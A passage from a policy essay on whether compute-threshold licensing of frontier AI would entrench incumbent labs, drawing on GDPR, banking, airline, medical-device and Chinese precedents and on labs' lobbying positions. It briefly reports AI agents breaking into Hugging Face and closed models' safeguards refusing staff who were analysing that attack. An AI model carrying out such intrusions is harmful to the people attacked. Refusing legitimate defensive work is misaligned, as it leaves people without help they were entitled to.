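A defender of the cliff would reply that open release at that scale can do irreversible harm. *AI Frontiers* concedes most of the premises. Users can sometimes remove an open model's safeguards very easily, and it may be impossible to withdraw the model if someone discovers a dangerous capability after release. Suppose testers miss such a capability and users discover it a month after release. A closed developer can withdraw the model and limit the exposure to about a month, but an open-weight model stays dangerous for as long as anyone keeps a copy. It is reasonable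 to want more confidence before an irreversible step, even if that puts open-weight developers at a disadvantage.

*AI Frontiers* answers that the evidence of catastrophic risk is too weak to justify restrictions, and that other safeguards exist, such as controls on the materials for making weapons. Its claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible help was easier to defend when it was written in August 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which makes the claim look dated for cyberattacks. But the same incident showed the value of open weights. According to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's staff when they asked for help analysing the attack, and they finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers.

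Both publications suggest ways to reduce the cliff while still addressing the risk. *AI Frontiers* would accept a documented decision to publish, along with outside evaluations done before release and shared with government institutes. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving leading laboratories some protection from antitrust law if they regularly publish capable open-weight models that have passed independent risk evaluations. Neither scheme requires custody after release. Both leave open what should happen when an evaluation is inconclusive, which is the main disagreement between the two sides.

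An American licence would also affect American open-weight developers more than Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese models made up 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. A Chinese developer could publish its weights abroad without an American licence, and American companies could probably still download them unless the law banned that too. An American start-up with the same strategy would need the licence. The licence could remove a domestic challenger while leaving the incumbents with foreign competition.

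### A model of openness rules

Qiu and colleagues study openness rules mathematically, though they model a penalty for staying closed, which is the reverse of a licence that makes open release difficult. Their game has two players. A "generalist" owns a general-purpose model with performance α0, and a "specialist" can improve it to α1 for a particular use. The regulator first sets an openness threshold θ between 0 (unreleased or fully closed) and 1 (fully open), and a penalty p for any model below it. Then:

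1. The players bargain over δ, the generalist's share of the revenue from a closed model.
2. The generalist chooses how open to make the model.
3. The specialist decides how much to improve it. A more open model is cheaper to improve, but the specialist pays more of the cost of running it.

Openness costs the generalist revenue but brings a reputational benefit, ε, and shifts some of the running cost, c, to the specialist. The generalist is indifferent between staying closed and just meeting the threshold when

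p = θ × [α0 + (δ − ε − c) × α1]

If the penalty is too small, the owner keeps the model closed. Suppose δ is 0.5, ε is 0.1, c is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.5. The penalty must then be about 0.7 to make the owner open a model with a starting performance of 1, and about 3.4 for a model with a starting performance of 5, because the owner gives up more by opening a better model.

If the rule's penalty is too small for the threshold, the generalist pays it and stays closed, which leaves both players worse off. For weak models, a well-chosen rule can make both players better off, because the specialist's improvements increase the revenue they share. For stronger models, it can transfer income from the generalist to the specialist and encourage more improvement.

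The EU's exemption for open models resembles this rule below 10^25 FLOP, where closed providers must complete paperwork that open providers avoid. Above that threshold, both have the same duties, so the exemption gives developers no incentive to open a model.

The game is less informative about entrenchment because it has only one generalist and no competing laboratories. It also leaves out safety risks. In the game, though, owners of the best models tend to keep them closed even without regulation. A licence that discouraged open release would then change little for the leaders. It would most hurt challengers that use open weights to win customers from them, such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

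### Who would hold the licence for a decentralised run?

Decentralised training makes custody of the weights a problem before the model is finished. In some designs, every participant holds a complete copy, so a participant ordered to stop could keep its copy and continue elsewhere. In others, each participant holds only a part that is useless alone, which makes theft harder but means nobody has the whole model to secure or test during training.

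The law also has to find a responsible developer. If 1,000 participants each supply 10^23 FLOP, the model reaches 10^26, although each participant used only a thousandth of that. Omaar's concern about who owns a model with many contributors applies here too. There seem to be three candidates for the licence:

- **The organiser**, which chooses the design and data and starts the run. This is the simplest answer, and it fits laws that cover whoever has started to train a model. But the organiser may have little money and no power over the participants' machines.
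- **Each participant.** This would multiply the paperwork by 1,000 and probably drive most of them away, since someone who lends a few chips has no reason to apply for a frontier licence.
- **The participants as a group.** SB 1047's definition of a "person" included a group of persons acting in concert, so the participants could have counted as one developer. Each would then have reason to worry about what the others did.

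Licensing only the organiser would harm competition least. It would not work for a training run that has no organiser, such as one that follows rules in published software and accepts anyone who joins. The regulator would then have to hold the participants responsible or leave the run unlicensed.

Checks on cloud companies would also miss decentralised training. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough compute to train a covered model. It defined a cluster as machines joined by data-centre networking of more than 100 gigabits per second, with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Thousands of computers connected over the internet would not count, even if together they had the same capacity.

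So far this is mostly a problem for the future. The 6ND formula gives these figures for three of the best-known runs:

| Run | Parameters and tokens | Training compute | Share of 10^25 FLOP | Share of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect), completed | 10 billion, 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B (Templar), completed | 72 billion, about 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.8% | 0.48% |
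| Consilience (Nous Research), as planned | 40 billion, 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 48% | 4.8% |

Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. If the compute used in the largest decentralised training run grew tenfold every year from that level, it would reach the European threshold in about 16 months and the American one in more than two years.

Until then, decentralised developers are more exposed to rules on other developers' models than to rules on their own. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by applying reinforcement learning to QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. A licence that stopped larger developers from publishing their weights would deprive projects like this of a starting point, even though the projects are far too small to need a licence.

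## Did comparable rules reduce competition in other industries?

Comparable rules have sometimes reduced competition, but by very different amounts. American airline regulators kept out every new national airline for 40 years. American bank rules that start at a size threshold seem to have cost banks about half a percent of their profits and hardly changed the number of banks.

No other industry has a licence triggered by training compute, so every comparison is partial. High concentration in a regulated industry is also weak evidence that the rule reduced competition. Azoulay and colleagues point out that a few firms often dominated industries such as disk drives and personal computers, which needed no licence, even though the technology spread widely. The useful studies compare an industry with what it would probably have looked like without the rule.

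### Privacy duties without an exemption for small firms

The EU began enforcing its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on 25 May 2018. The law covers firms of every size that handle Europeans' personal data, and fines can reach 4% of a firm's worldwide revenue. It is therefore a useful case for checking whether fixed compliance costs cause the harm critics expect.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (*Privacy & market concentration*, 2022) studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and similar services. They visited more than 27,000 popular sites repeatedly during 2018, posing as a French user, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted. A week after enforcement of the GDPR began, the average site had cut its suppliers from about 14.5 to 12.5.

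Sites mostly dropped the smaller suppliers. The table shows the effect on the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American regulators at the time considered a market highly concentrated if it scored above 2,500.

| Type of supplier | Before enforcement | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 146 | 171 | 146 |
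| Advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | 1,862 |
| Visitor statistics | 4,116 | 4,355 | 4,093 |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | 4,103 |
| Privacy compliance | 3,925 | 4,116 | 5,985 |

The overall 17% rise in concentration started from a very low level and was equivalent to going from 68 equal-sized firms to 58. In advertising, the change was equivalent to going from 29 equal-sized firms to 23, then back to 27 by the end of the year.

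The gains went to Google and Facebook. Sites that used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Among all other suppliers, concentration fell by 6%.

In most categories, this doesn't look like entrenchment, in the sense of a lasting fall in competition, because concentration was back to normal within about six months. But regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so concentration may have recovered because sites stopped worrying about being fined. The use of suppliers had also been growing by about 6% a year, so a return to the old level could hide some lost growth. Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to settle this, and they put more trust in the sharp change during the first week.

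Customers seem to have dropped the small suppliers, perhaps because a large supplier had a better product or looked legally safer. This could have happened even if the small suppliers could afford to comply with the GDPR. Compute-threshold licensing could also drive customers away from challengers if businesses feared that a challenger might lose its licence and leave them without a model. Unlike the GDPR, though, it would exempt every developer below the threshold, and customers could easily check whether a developer above it had a licence.

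A second study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), found a much larger effect. It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About 1.4 million apps left the store in the year around when GDPR took effect, 1.1 million more than usual. The apps that left accounted for only about 3.3% of total use.

The fall in new apps was more serious. Apps often entered the data months after their release, which always made the newest groups look too small, so the study compared groups of apps at the same age. On that basis, entry fell by 47% after the law took effect, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. If developers could predict which apps would succeed, the law should mostly have discouraged the failures, but it seems to have discouraged future successes almost as much.

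Janßen and colleagues estimate from this that consumers' benefit from apps would eventually fall by about a third. They assume the lost apps were a random sample of all apps, which is a little pessimistic because entry of successful apps fell by less than entry overall.

Janßen and colleagues' evidence on exit is also weaker than their evidence on entry. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers left Google's store, compared with 38% to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU. Either the law affected developers everywhere or something else caused the exits. Google had been removing low-quality apps, and its store had already lost several hundred thousand by the end of April 2018, before the law took effect. The number of apps in Apple's store hardly changed that spring. Janßen and colleagues reply that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to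 explain the spike in exits.

But new entry also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain. In the same study's survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Those shares suggest a real effect, but probably a smaller one than the headline figures. The survey may understate the effect, though, because it missed developers who had already given up.

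Most of this damage probably came from people abandoning spare-time apps over a few hundred euros of legal work. Compute-threshold licensing wouldn't have that effect, because nobody trains a model above 10^26 FLOP in their spare time. The finding that success is unpredictable does apply to some extent. If nobody can tell which start-up will become the next serious challenger, a rule that discourages a tenth of them will also discourage about a tenth of the future challengers. But success is presumably easier to predict for companies that have already raised $140 million for a training run than for new apps.

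### Firms that stay below a threshold

French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, report detailed staff information to the labour ministry, and meet several other requirements that don't apply to smaller firms. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these rules using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007.

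The method relies on the fact that larger firms normally become rarer at a steady rate, a pattern known as a power law. In France there are too many firms just below 50 employees, too few just above, and fewer than expected at every larger size. The size of these distortions shows how much firms were willing to give up to avoid the rules.

The rules are equivalent to a tax of about 2.3% on labour, but this estimate depends heavily on how quickly firms become less efficient as they grow. Other plausible assumptions give anything from 0.7% to 5.9%. The effect on firms' behaviour is clearer. Of firms with 49 employees, 12% had the same number the following year, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52. In an average year, about 700 firms grew past 47 employees but only about 550 grew past 49. The threshold therefore seems to have stopped or delayed about a fifth of the firms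 that would otherwise have crossed it.

However, the largest firms didn't benefit. Regulated firms hired fewer people, which lowered wages, so workers lost the most and exempt firms could hire more cheaply. Garicano and colleagues estimate that, if wages adjust fully, the rules made small firms 9% larger and large firms 2.5% smaller. Critics of compute thresholds predict the reverse, that licensing would favor large developers over small ones.

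The result depends on the kind of cost, though. A labour tax grows with the firm, so it continues to burden the largest ones. Suppose instead that crossing the threshold brings only a fixed cost, which is closer to an AI licence. In the same model, wages still fall, but a firm well above the threshold pays the cost once and then benefits from cheaper labour. Firms far above and far below the threshold both grow, while those in between lose out.

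In AI, the price of renting chips might play the role of wages. If a licence kept some developers below the threshold, they would rent fewer chips, and the price might fall slightly for everybody else. The leaders and the small exempt developers would gain a little, while the challengers that had been about to cross the threshold would lose. The effect on chip prices would probably be tiny, but this division of gains and losses fits the worry about challengers near the threshold better than a simple split between large and small firms does.

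American banking offers some evidence for this pattern. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter rules on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and still stricter ones above $50 billion. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) applied much the same method as the French study to banks' assets. For every 100 banks with $9–10 billion in assets, there were 109 with $10–11 billion before the act and 42 afterwards. There was no similar drop at round numbers that had no legal meaning, such as $20 billion.

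Despite this clustering, the estimated cost is small. Crossing $10 billion in assets costs a bank about 0.41% of its annual profits. A bank above $50 billion pays 0.52% in total, or about $4.2 million a year for a bank with exactly $50 billion. Surveys of banks gave much higher figures, including 1.8% and 9.9% of profits, but the banks had an interest in exaggerating, as do the trade groups that have called official estimates of AI compliance costs too low.

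A bank heading for $10.5 billion in assets gives up little by stopping at $9.9 billion, so even a modest cost of crossing the $10 billion threshold can lead it to stop. Similarly, if AI models start to cluster just below 10^26 FLOP, that would not necessarily mean the law is very expensive for developers.

Alvero and colleagues then simulated the banking industry with and without the act. With the act, the largest banks gained market share despite facing the strictest rules, because medium-sized banks limited their growth and fewer small banks entered. Of these threshold studies, this one comes closest to confirming that a size threshold can entrench incumbents. But the total number of banks fell by only 0.18%, and the result depends on other assumptions the researchers chose for their model. The actual fall in bank entry after 2010 also had other likely causes, including very low interest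 rates.

A study of an older banking law supports the claim about growth. The Community Reinvestment Act encourages banks to lend in the poorer areas they serve. A reform that took effect in 1995 eased the requirements for banks with less than $250 million in assets. *Strategically Staying Small* (2022) finds that banks with $200–250 million in assets then grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly. There was no sign of this slowdown before the reform.

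As with a compute threshold, a growing firm can anticipate both kinds of threshold and choose to stay below them. In these cases, only firms that would otherwise have ended up slightly above the threshold stayed below it. The affected banks would have had up to about $11 billion in assets instead of $10 billion, and the affected French firms would have had up to about 59 employees instead of 49.

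A French manufacturer can stay profitably at 49 employees for years, but an AI developer that stops growing falls behind, so holding back to avoid a light duty would make little sense. If a challenger's training compute grows fivefold a year, it will go from the threshold to 20% above it in about six weeks. The comparison is much less reassuring for a licence that officials can refuse, because none of these French firms or American banks needed permission to grow past their thresholds.

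### Permission to enter an industry

The US Civil Aeronautics Board is the best-known example of a licensing agency that shut out new competitors. From 1938 to 1978, it decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. A new airline had to show that the "public convenience and necessity" required its service, and existing airlines could argue that they already provided enough.

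The board never admitted a new trunk airline, meaning a large carrier on the main national routes. A Senate subcommittee chaired by Edward Kennedy reported in 1975 that the board had approved none of the 79 companies that had applied to enter the scheduled airline business since 1950.

Flights within a single state are a reasonable control group, because the board had no power over them. Pacific Southwest Airlines in California and Southwest in Texas entered without its permission and charged roughly half the interstate fare for similar distances. So companies were willing and able to enter, and licensing kept them off the interstate routes.

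Like the board, a regulator that licensed AI developers could refuse entry, and incumbents would have at least an informal part in deciding what a newcomer must prove. But under the AI proposals the regulator would judge whether a model is safe, while the board judged whether the market needed another airline. A regulator that judges market need will refuse competitors even if it does its job honestly, since almost any newcomer takes customers from someone.

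Airlines also had to meet federal safety rules, which didn't prevent Pacific Southwest or Southwest from operating. After Congress abolished the economic controls in 1978, many new airlines entered while the safety rules stayed in place. *Certified Safe* bases its scheme for AI mainly on the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft, and cites only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That record is evidence that certification can protect the public, but it doesn't show how many aircraft makers would exist without it.

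The history of the airlines is therefore a strong argument against giving an AI regulator any duty to consider the health of the industry, but a weaker one against safety licensing. Safety licensing could still come to protect established developers, for example if officials began to think that a few well-known laboratories were easier to supervise.

### Permission to sell a product

Medical devices are a closer match, because officials judge each product's safety before it goes on sale. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern found that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk device to market in the United States waited 34% (7.2 months) longer for approval than the companies that followed it. Stern estimates that a delay this long adds at least 7% to the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

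The first device of a given type seems to have taken longer to approve because officials were unsure what to ask for. Approval became meaningfully faster once the regulator published objective guidelines for that type of device. The newness of the technology explained little of the difference.

For AI, this could help challengers that are catching up. If the leading laboratory had to license the first model with a new capability, and a follower then waited seven months less for its own license, the follower could make up a four-month technical lead. This would work only if officials had learned enough from the first application before deciding the second. They would also have to treat an unfamiliar company's model as the same type of product, which is less obvious for two AI models than for, say, two artificial heart valves.

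Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be first with a new type of device. This fits the idea that a long and uncertain wait is harder on a company with little money, although small firms may have had other reasons to hold back. If an AI licence worked the same way, many companies would follow the leaders and customers would get cheaper models, but the leaders would face little competition at the frontier.

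The 7% figure is probably too low an estimate of what a seven-month delay would cost an AI developer. A medical device stays much the same for years, so the delay uses up a modest part of its commercial life. If the leading laboratories replace their models every six months, the same delay could make a model obsolete before its release.

### China's approval system for AI services

China already requires something close to a licence for chatbots. Since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its model with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The law calls this a filing, but officials can delay it until they are satisfied, so in practice it works as an approval.

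The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, counted 302 approved services by the end of 2024, 238 of them approved that year. The first approvals, in August 2023, went to both large companies such as Baidu and start-ups such as Zhipu AI and MiniMax. Services that use another company's approved model go through a simpler registration.

New developers kept appearing under this system. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, both founded in 2023, built two of the world's strongest series of open-weight models. This is good evidence that requiring approval before release doesn't necessarily prevent new firms from competing with the first few.

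The Chinese case is less good evidence that an American licence would be harmless. The Chinese total counts services rather than developers, and many of the services are specialised products that may not have been intended to compete with a general chatbot. The official lists don't show how long applicants waited, how many failed or how many never applied. Without those figures, nobody can say how many more developers there would have been without the rule. American chatbots were also largely absent from the Chinese market, so domestic start-ups faced less competition.

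The approval also differs from a compute-threshold licence because it applies to public services, whatever compute went into the model. A company can train a model of any size without approval. Much of the assessment concerns political content, for which a 2024 national standard gives applicants a fairly definite target. They must assemble a large bank of test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Developers can practise for that test, but there is not yet an equally definite one for whether a frontier model could help cause a catastrophe.

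The Chinese and medical cases both suggest that newcomers cope better when the regulator publishes what they have to show, even if the requirement is demanding. Under a licence that relied on a broad judgement about acceptable risk, newcomers would not have this guidance, at least in the first years.

### Regulation that helped entrants

The privacy law that briefly strengthened Google also created business for other companies. Johnson and colleagues found that websites' use of privacy-compliance suppliers, which help sites ask visitors for consent, more than doubled by the end of 2018. They added 17 suppliers' web addresses to their list by hand because the earlier classification had left out new entrants.

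TrustArc, which had been the leading supplier in this category, did badly. Among sites that had used both TrustArc and a competitor and later dropped one of them, none kept TrustArc. There were few such sites, so this is better evidence that TrustArc lost ground than of how much it lost. Regulation let new companies displace the old leader, but the category also became much more concentrated, with its concentration index rising from about 3,800 to almost 6,000.

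An AI licence would probably create similar openings for companies that test models, write safety documents or secure data centres. These openings wouldn't add competitors at the frontier unless one of the companies later started training models itself.

A certificate of quality could help challengers more directly. Suppose a hospital is choosing between a famous AI lab and a start-up whose model costs half as much. The hospital can't test either model for dangerous faults, so it may pick the famous lab to be safe, much as websites seem to have kept Google. If both models had passed the same official test, the start-up's lack of reputation would matter less. The incumbent would gain little from the certificate because customers already trusted it.

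This benefit depends on customers trusting the examination, and it disappears if challengers wait much longer than incumbents for their results. A voluntary certificate would help the start-up sell to the hospital just as well, while leaving other developers free to release their models without one. A compulsory licence is better here only if too few developers would join a voluntary scheme for customers to notice it.

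## Do frontier developers want these rules, and what would that show?

Frontier developers disagree about which rules they want. Anthropic now asks for the government to have the power to block unsafe models during training as well as at release. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposed compulsory tests with no power to block models. Meta has resisted several of the main proposals, and it campaigns for unrestricted open weights.

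These positions are weak evidence about entrenchment. A company may support a rule because it fears the technology, because the rule would hurt its rivals, or both. It may also misjudge what the rule would do. The provisions each company asks for are better evidence.

### What the companies have supported and opposed

Apart from Altman's 2023 call for a licensing agency, most of the record of developers' positions concerns duties lighter than licensing. Even in 2023, OpenAI wanted lighter rules in Europe. Time reported in June of that year that the company had urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default.

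| Date | Proposal | What it involves | Company positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | SB 1047 | Safety plans, shutdown capability, audits | OpenAI, Google and Meta objected. Anthropic asked for changes, then thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk of xAI was in favour |
| July–August 2025 | EU code of practice | Voluntary standards for testing, security and documents | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused |
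| August–September 2025 | SB 53 | Disclosure | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked California to treat companies that follow the European code as compliant |
| 2025–2026 | RAISE Act and SB 315 | Disclosure, plus audits in Illinois | Anthropic supported both. OpenAI later proposed them as a basis for federal law |
| 2 June 2026 | OpenAI's federal blueprint | Compulsory tests, annual audits, preemption of state law | OpenAI's own proposal |
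| 10 June 2026 | Anthropic's framework | Outside evaluation, with options for blocking a release | Anthropic's own proposal |
| 24 July 2026 | Open-weights letter | No early restrictions on open-weight models | Meta helped lead it. OpenAI joined within days. Anthropic did not |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei's "pacing" essay | Resident evaluators and a coordinated slowdown | The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of it |
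| 30 November 2026 | Amodei's second essay | Power to block training as well as release | Anthropic's own proposal |

Only Altman in 2023 and Anthropic in 2026 asked that officials be able to stop a model. The other positions concern disclosure, audits, tests or which level of government should make the rules. Federal lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but not which side it took.

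Anthropic attributes its change of position to new evidence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says he had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. He had seen this with Anthropic's own safety policy, where a fixed list of requirements could direct 95% of the compliance effort to items that mattered little. Disclosure seemed the safer choice in 2025. He thinks the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, then made the danger clear enough to justify binding tests.

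OpenAI has also moved towards regulation, but prefers it at the federal level. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, calls the company's approach "reverse federalism", in which states agree on similar laws and Congress then adopts a national version. The companies can easily accept the state laws as a starting point. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice passed. Industry influence could explain that pattern, as could legislators' reluctance to require untried measures.

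### Tests with and without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require a federal evaluation of the most capable models before release. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would recommend precautions, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release it without penalty.

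This scheme is compulsory testing rather than licensing. In a commentary, Khan (2026) of the think tank Institute for Security + Technology compares it to a government red team with a disclosure duty.

OpenAI says a framework should not lock today's industry structure into law, but it doesn't say where the threshold should be. Khan calls the audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches as it enters the frontier tier, and says their effect on competition depends on the threshold and on who pays. The cost would probably be small, since an outside evaluation at 10^26 FLOP costs about $450,000 according to estimates for Europe. The automatic release after a missed deadline also protects challengers from the long waits that make licensing dangerous for them, although Khan objects that it weakens the rule most when the regulator is busiest.

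Khan's concern about measurement is more serious for competition. OpenAI wants CAISI to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. There is no agreed method yet, so CAISI would develop one with the leading developers and use figures they supply. Even a neutral law could then rely on tests designed around incumbents' models. Khan wants CAISI to publish its methods, have them independently checked and keep the final say over them. She also thinks that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government could assess them itself instead of creating a market of private assessors paid by the laboratories.

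OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that haven't undergone a recognised safety evaluation, a less noticed request that could hurt challengers more directly. A newcomer waiting for its first evaluation couldn't sell to those agencies, while leading developers already work with CAISI. The harm would be small if evaluations were quick and open to everyone. But if the evaluation deadline is missed, the blueprint only lets the developer release its model, with no provision allowing agencies to buy it.

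Anthropic (2026) proposed a stronger scheme eight days later. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire a qualified outside evaluator, and an agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- the developer hadn't completed or published the required reports or evaluation
- the evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough
- the evaluator lacked the time or access to do the job properly
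- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with precautions in place.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further covered models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic offers several ways to limit this power, including making the agency go to court first and forbidding it to act on its own assessment of risk.

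This scheme isn't quite a licence, because developers wouldn't need permission for each release. But two of the four violations concern the quality of the evaluator. If the few good evaluators were busy with the leading laboratories, a challenger could be in breach for hiring a weaker one.

The coverage threshold matters as much as the veto. Anthropic's proposal would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The hypothetical start-up with $20 million in revenue and a $1.2 billion research budget has only light duties in California but would face the full set under this proposal. So would the hypothetical large company that escapes the state laws by training ten models just below 10^26 FLOP.

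WIRED reports that Anthropic is also pressing states for tougher rules. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local lobbying, told the magazine it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED doubts this, since a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars and a handful of promising start-ups could meet the threshold. Fernandez is probably right about most start-ups, but entrenchment depends on how the rules affect those few.

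### Amodei's slowdown and Sacks's reply

Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026. The June blueprint had already included compulsory evaluations, so this was less of a change than it sounded. The larger dispute began three days later, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down so that safety work can keep up. He acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had already brought accusations of regulatory capture.

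Amodei's plan had three parts, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. American companies would coordinate on safety standards, with antitrust waivers from the government if necessary. Democratic governments would also seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, so that Chinese companies didn't speed up while American ones slowed down. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Altman promised to match the first commitment. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says that Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed variations within hours.

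David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was previously his AI adviser, replied on 13 September in a post quoted by Townhall (2026). He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead", arguing that their two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. If they insisted on their preferred regulations first, he said, it would show that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

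Sacks is right that either company could slow down alone, but it may then lose its lead to the other, to Google or to a Chinese developer. A joint agreement between the two would avoid part of that problem but create an antitrust problem. Both a sincere company and a cynical one would therefore want a law that binds everybody, so we can't use Sacks's test to tell them apart.

He also accused the companies of wanting an approval process that "supersedes product liability". Their published proposals contradict this. Anthropic's June framework says that following the rules should give a developer no immunity or presumption against liability, and OpenAI's blueprint rejects blanket safe harbours. A jury might still be more lenient with a company that had passed an official test. A Townhall column by Erick Erickson repeats the common objection that audits are a fixed cost, which weighs more on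 smaller developers, and adds that liability grows with the harm a product does. The distinction is fair, but an audit costs little compared with a $140 million training run. Erickson says that Claude wrote nearly all of the column, which isn't evidence either way.

His allies' complaint about the evaluators is better founded. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties don't show that METR's work is biased, but they are a good reason not to let Anthropic choose who inspects its competitors. In its framework, Anthropic suggests financial disclosure, cooling-off periods and randomly assigned evaluators, which would address much of this concern if legislators made them compulsory.

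The American Conservative argues that a joint slowdown would work like a cartel, letting loss-making incumbents cut their spending on training without fear of being overtaken. It compares this to a plan that Gerard Swope of General Electric proposed during the Great Depression, under which trade associations would keep prices high. Swope's plan covered only firms with at least 50 employees, so exempting small firms doesn't prove that a scheme is harmless.

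A cartel that restrains only its own members loses customers to outsiders. If Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down while Moonshot AI and other challengers didn't, the challengers would narrow the gap. The slowdown would protect incumbents only if something also held the challengers back, such as a shortage of chips or a licence that applied to them. An antitrust waiver combined with a licensing scheme would therefore be much worse for competition than either one alone.

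### The speed limit

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement. Stanton (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which makes new rules more likely.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises five principles for regulation proposed by Anthropic's CEO. They would apply to companies at or near the frontier. Government bodies or licensed third parties would test the models, and officials could halt training, internal use or release through a defined procedure. A developer would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to improve its successors.

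The wait could help or hurt challengers, depending on how the law defined a greatly improved model. If the term meant a model better than any other developer's, only the leader would have to wait. If the rule then delayed the leader's next model by the full 90 days, a challenger four months behind would close the gap to about one month. The real effect would be smaller, because the leader's researchers could keep working with older models. If the law instead compared each model with the same developer's previous one, a challenger with a greatly improved model would have to wait too, and the gap would stay at four months.

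Anthropic has begun to restrain itself, but less than it wants the law to require. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait and has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay costs money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. Sacks would reply that safer models are good business after the Hugging Face attack, and he may be right about that too.

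Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) interprets the proposals as a plan to give Anthropic's associates control of AI development. The second essay makes it more important who appoints the testers, since their findings could stop a competitor's training run. It doesn't show whether the testers would favour Anthropic.

### Who gains from open weights

Critics of regulation have commercial interests too. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta led an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. AI Central reports that the number of signatories grew from 25 companies to more than 270 within two weeks. On 22 July, 179 start-ups made a similar appeal to the White House through the Little Tech Association.

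Most of the signatories have a clear commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it benefits when thousands of companies run their own. Microsoft can rent computers to those companies. Meta releases open-weight models. Palantir had announced weeks earlier that it would build custom open-weight models with Nvidia for government agencies. Start-ups want models that cost less than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and their investors gain when they pay less for AI.

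Anthropic didn't sign, and some people took this to mean it wanted restrictions on its competitors. Amodei replied on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He asked instead for tighter export controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

AI Central notes that these requests suit Anthropic commercially. A test that treats open and closed models alike can still burden open models more, because their developers can't fix downloaded copies. The other two requests are unrelated to licensing, but they may affect challengers more than anything in the state laws. Chinese developers need advanced chips to catch up by scaling, and distillation is one of the cheaper ways to catch up without scaling.

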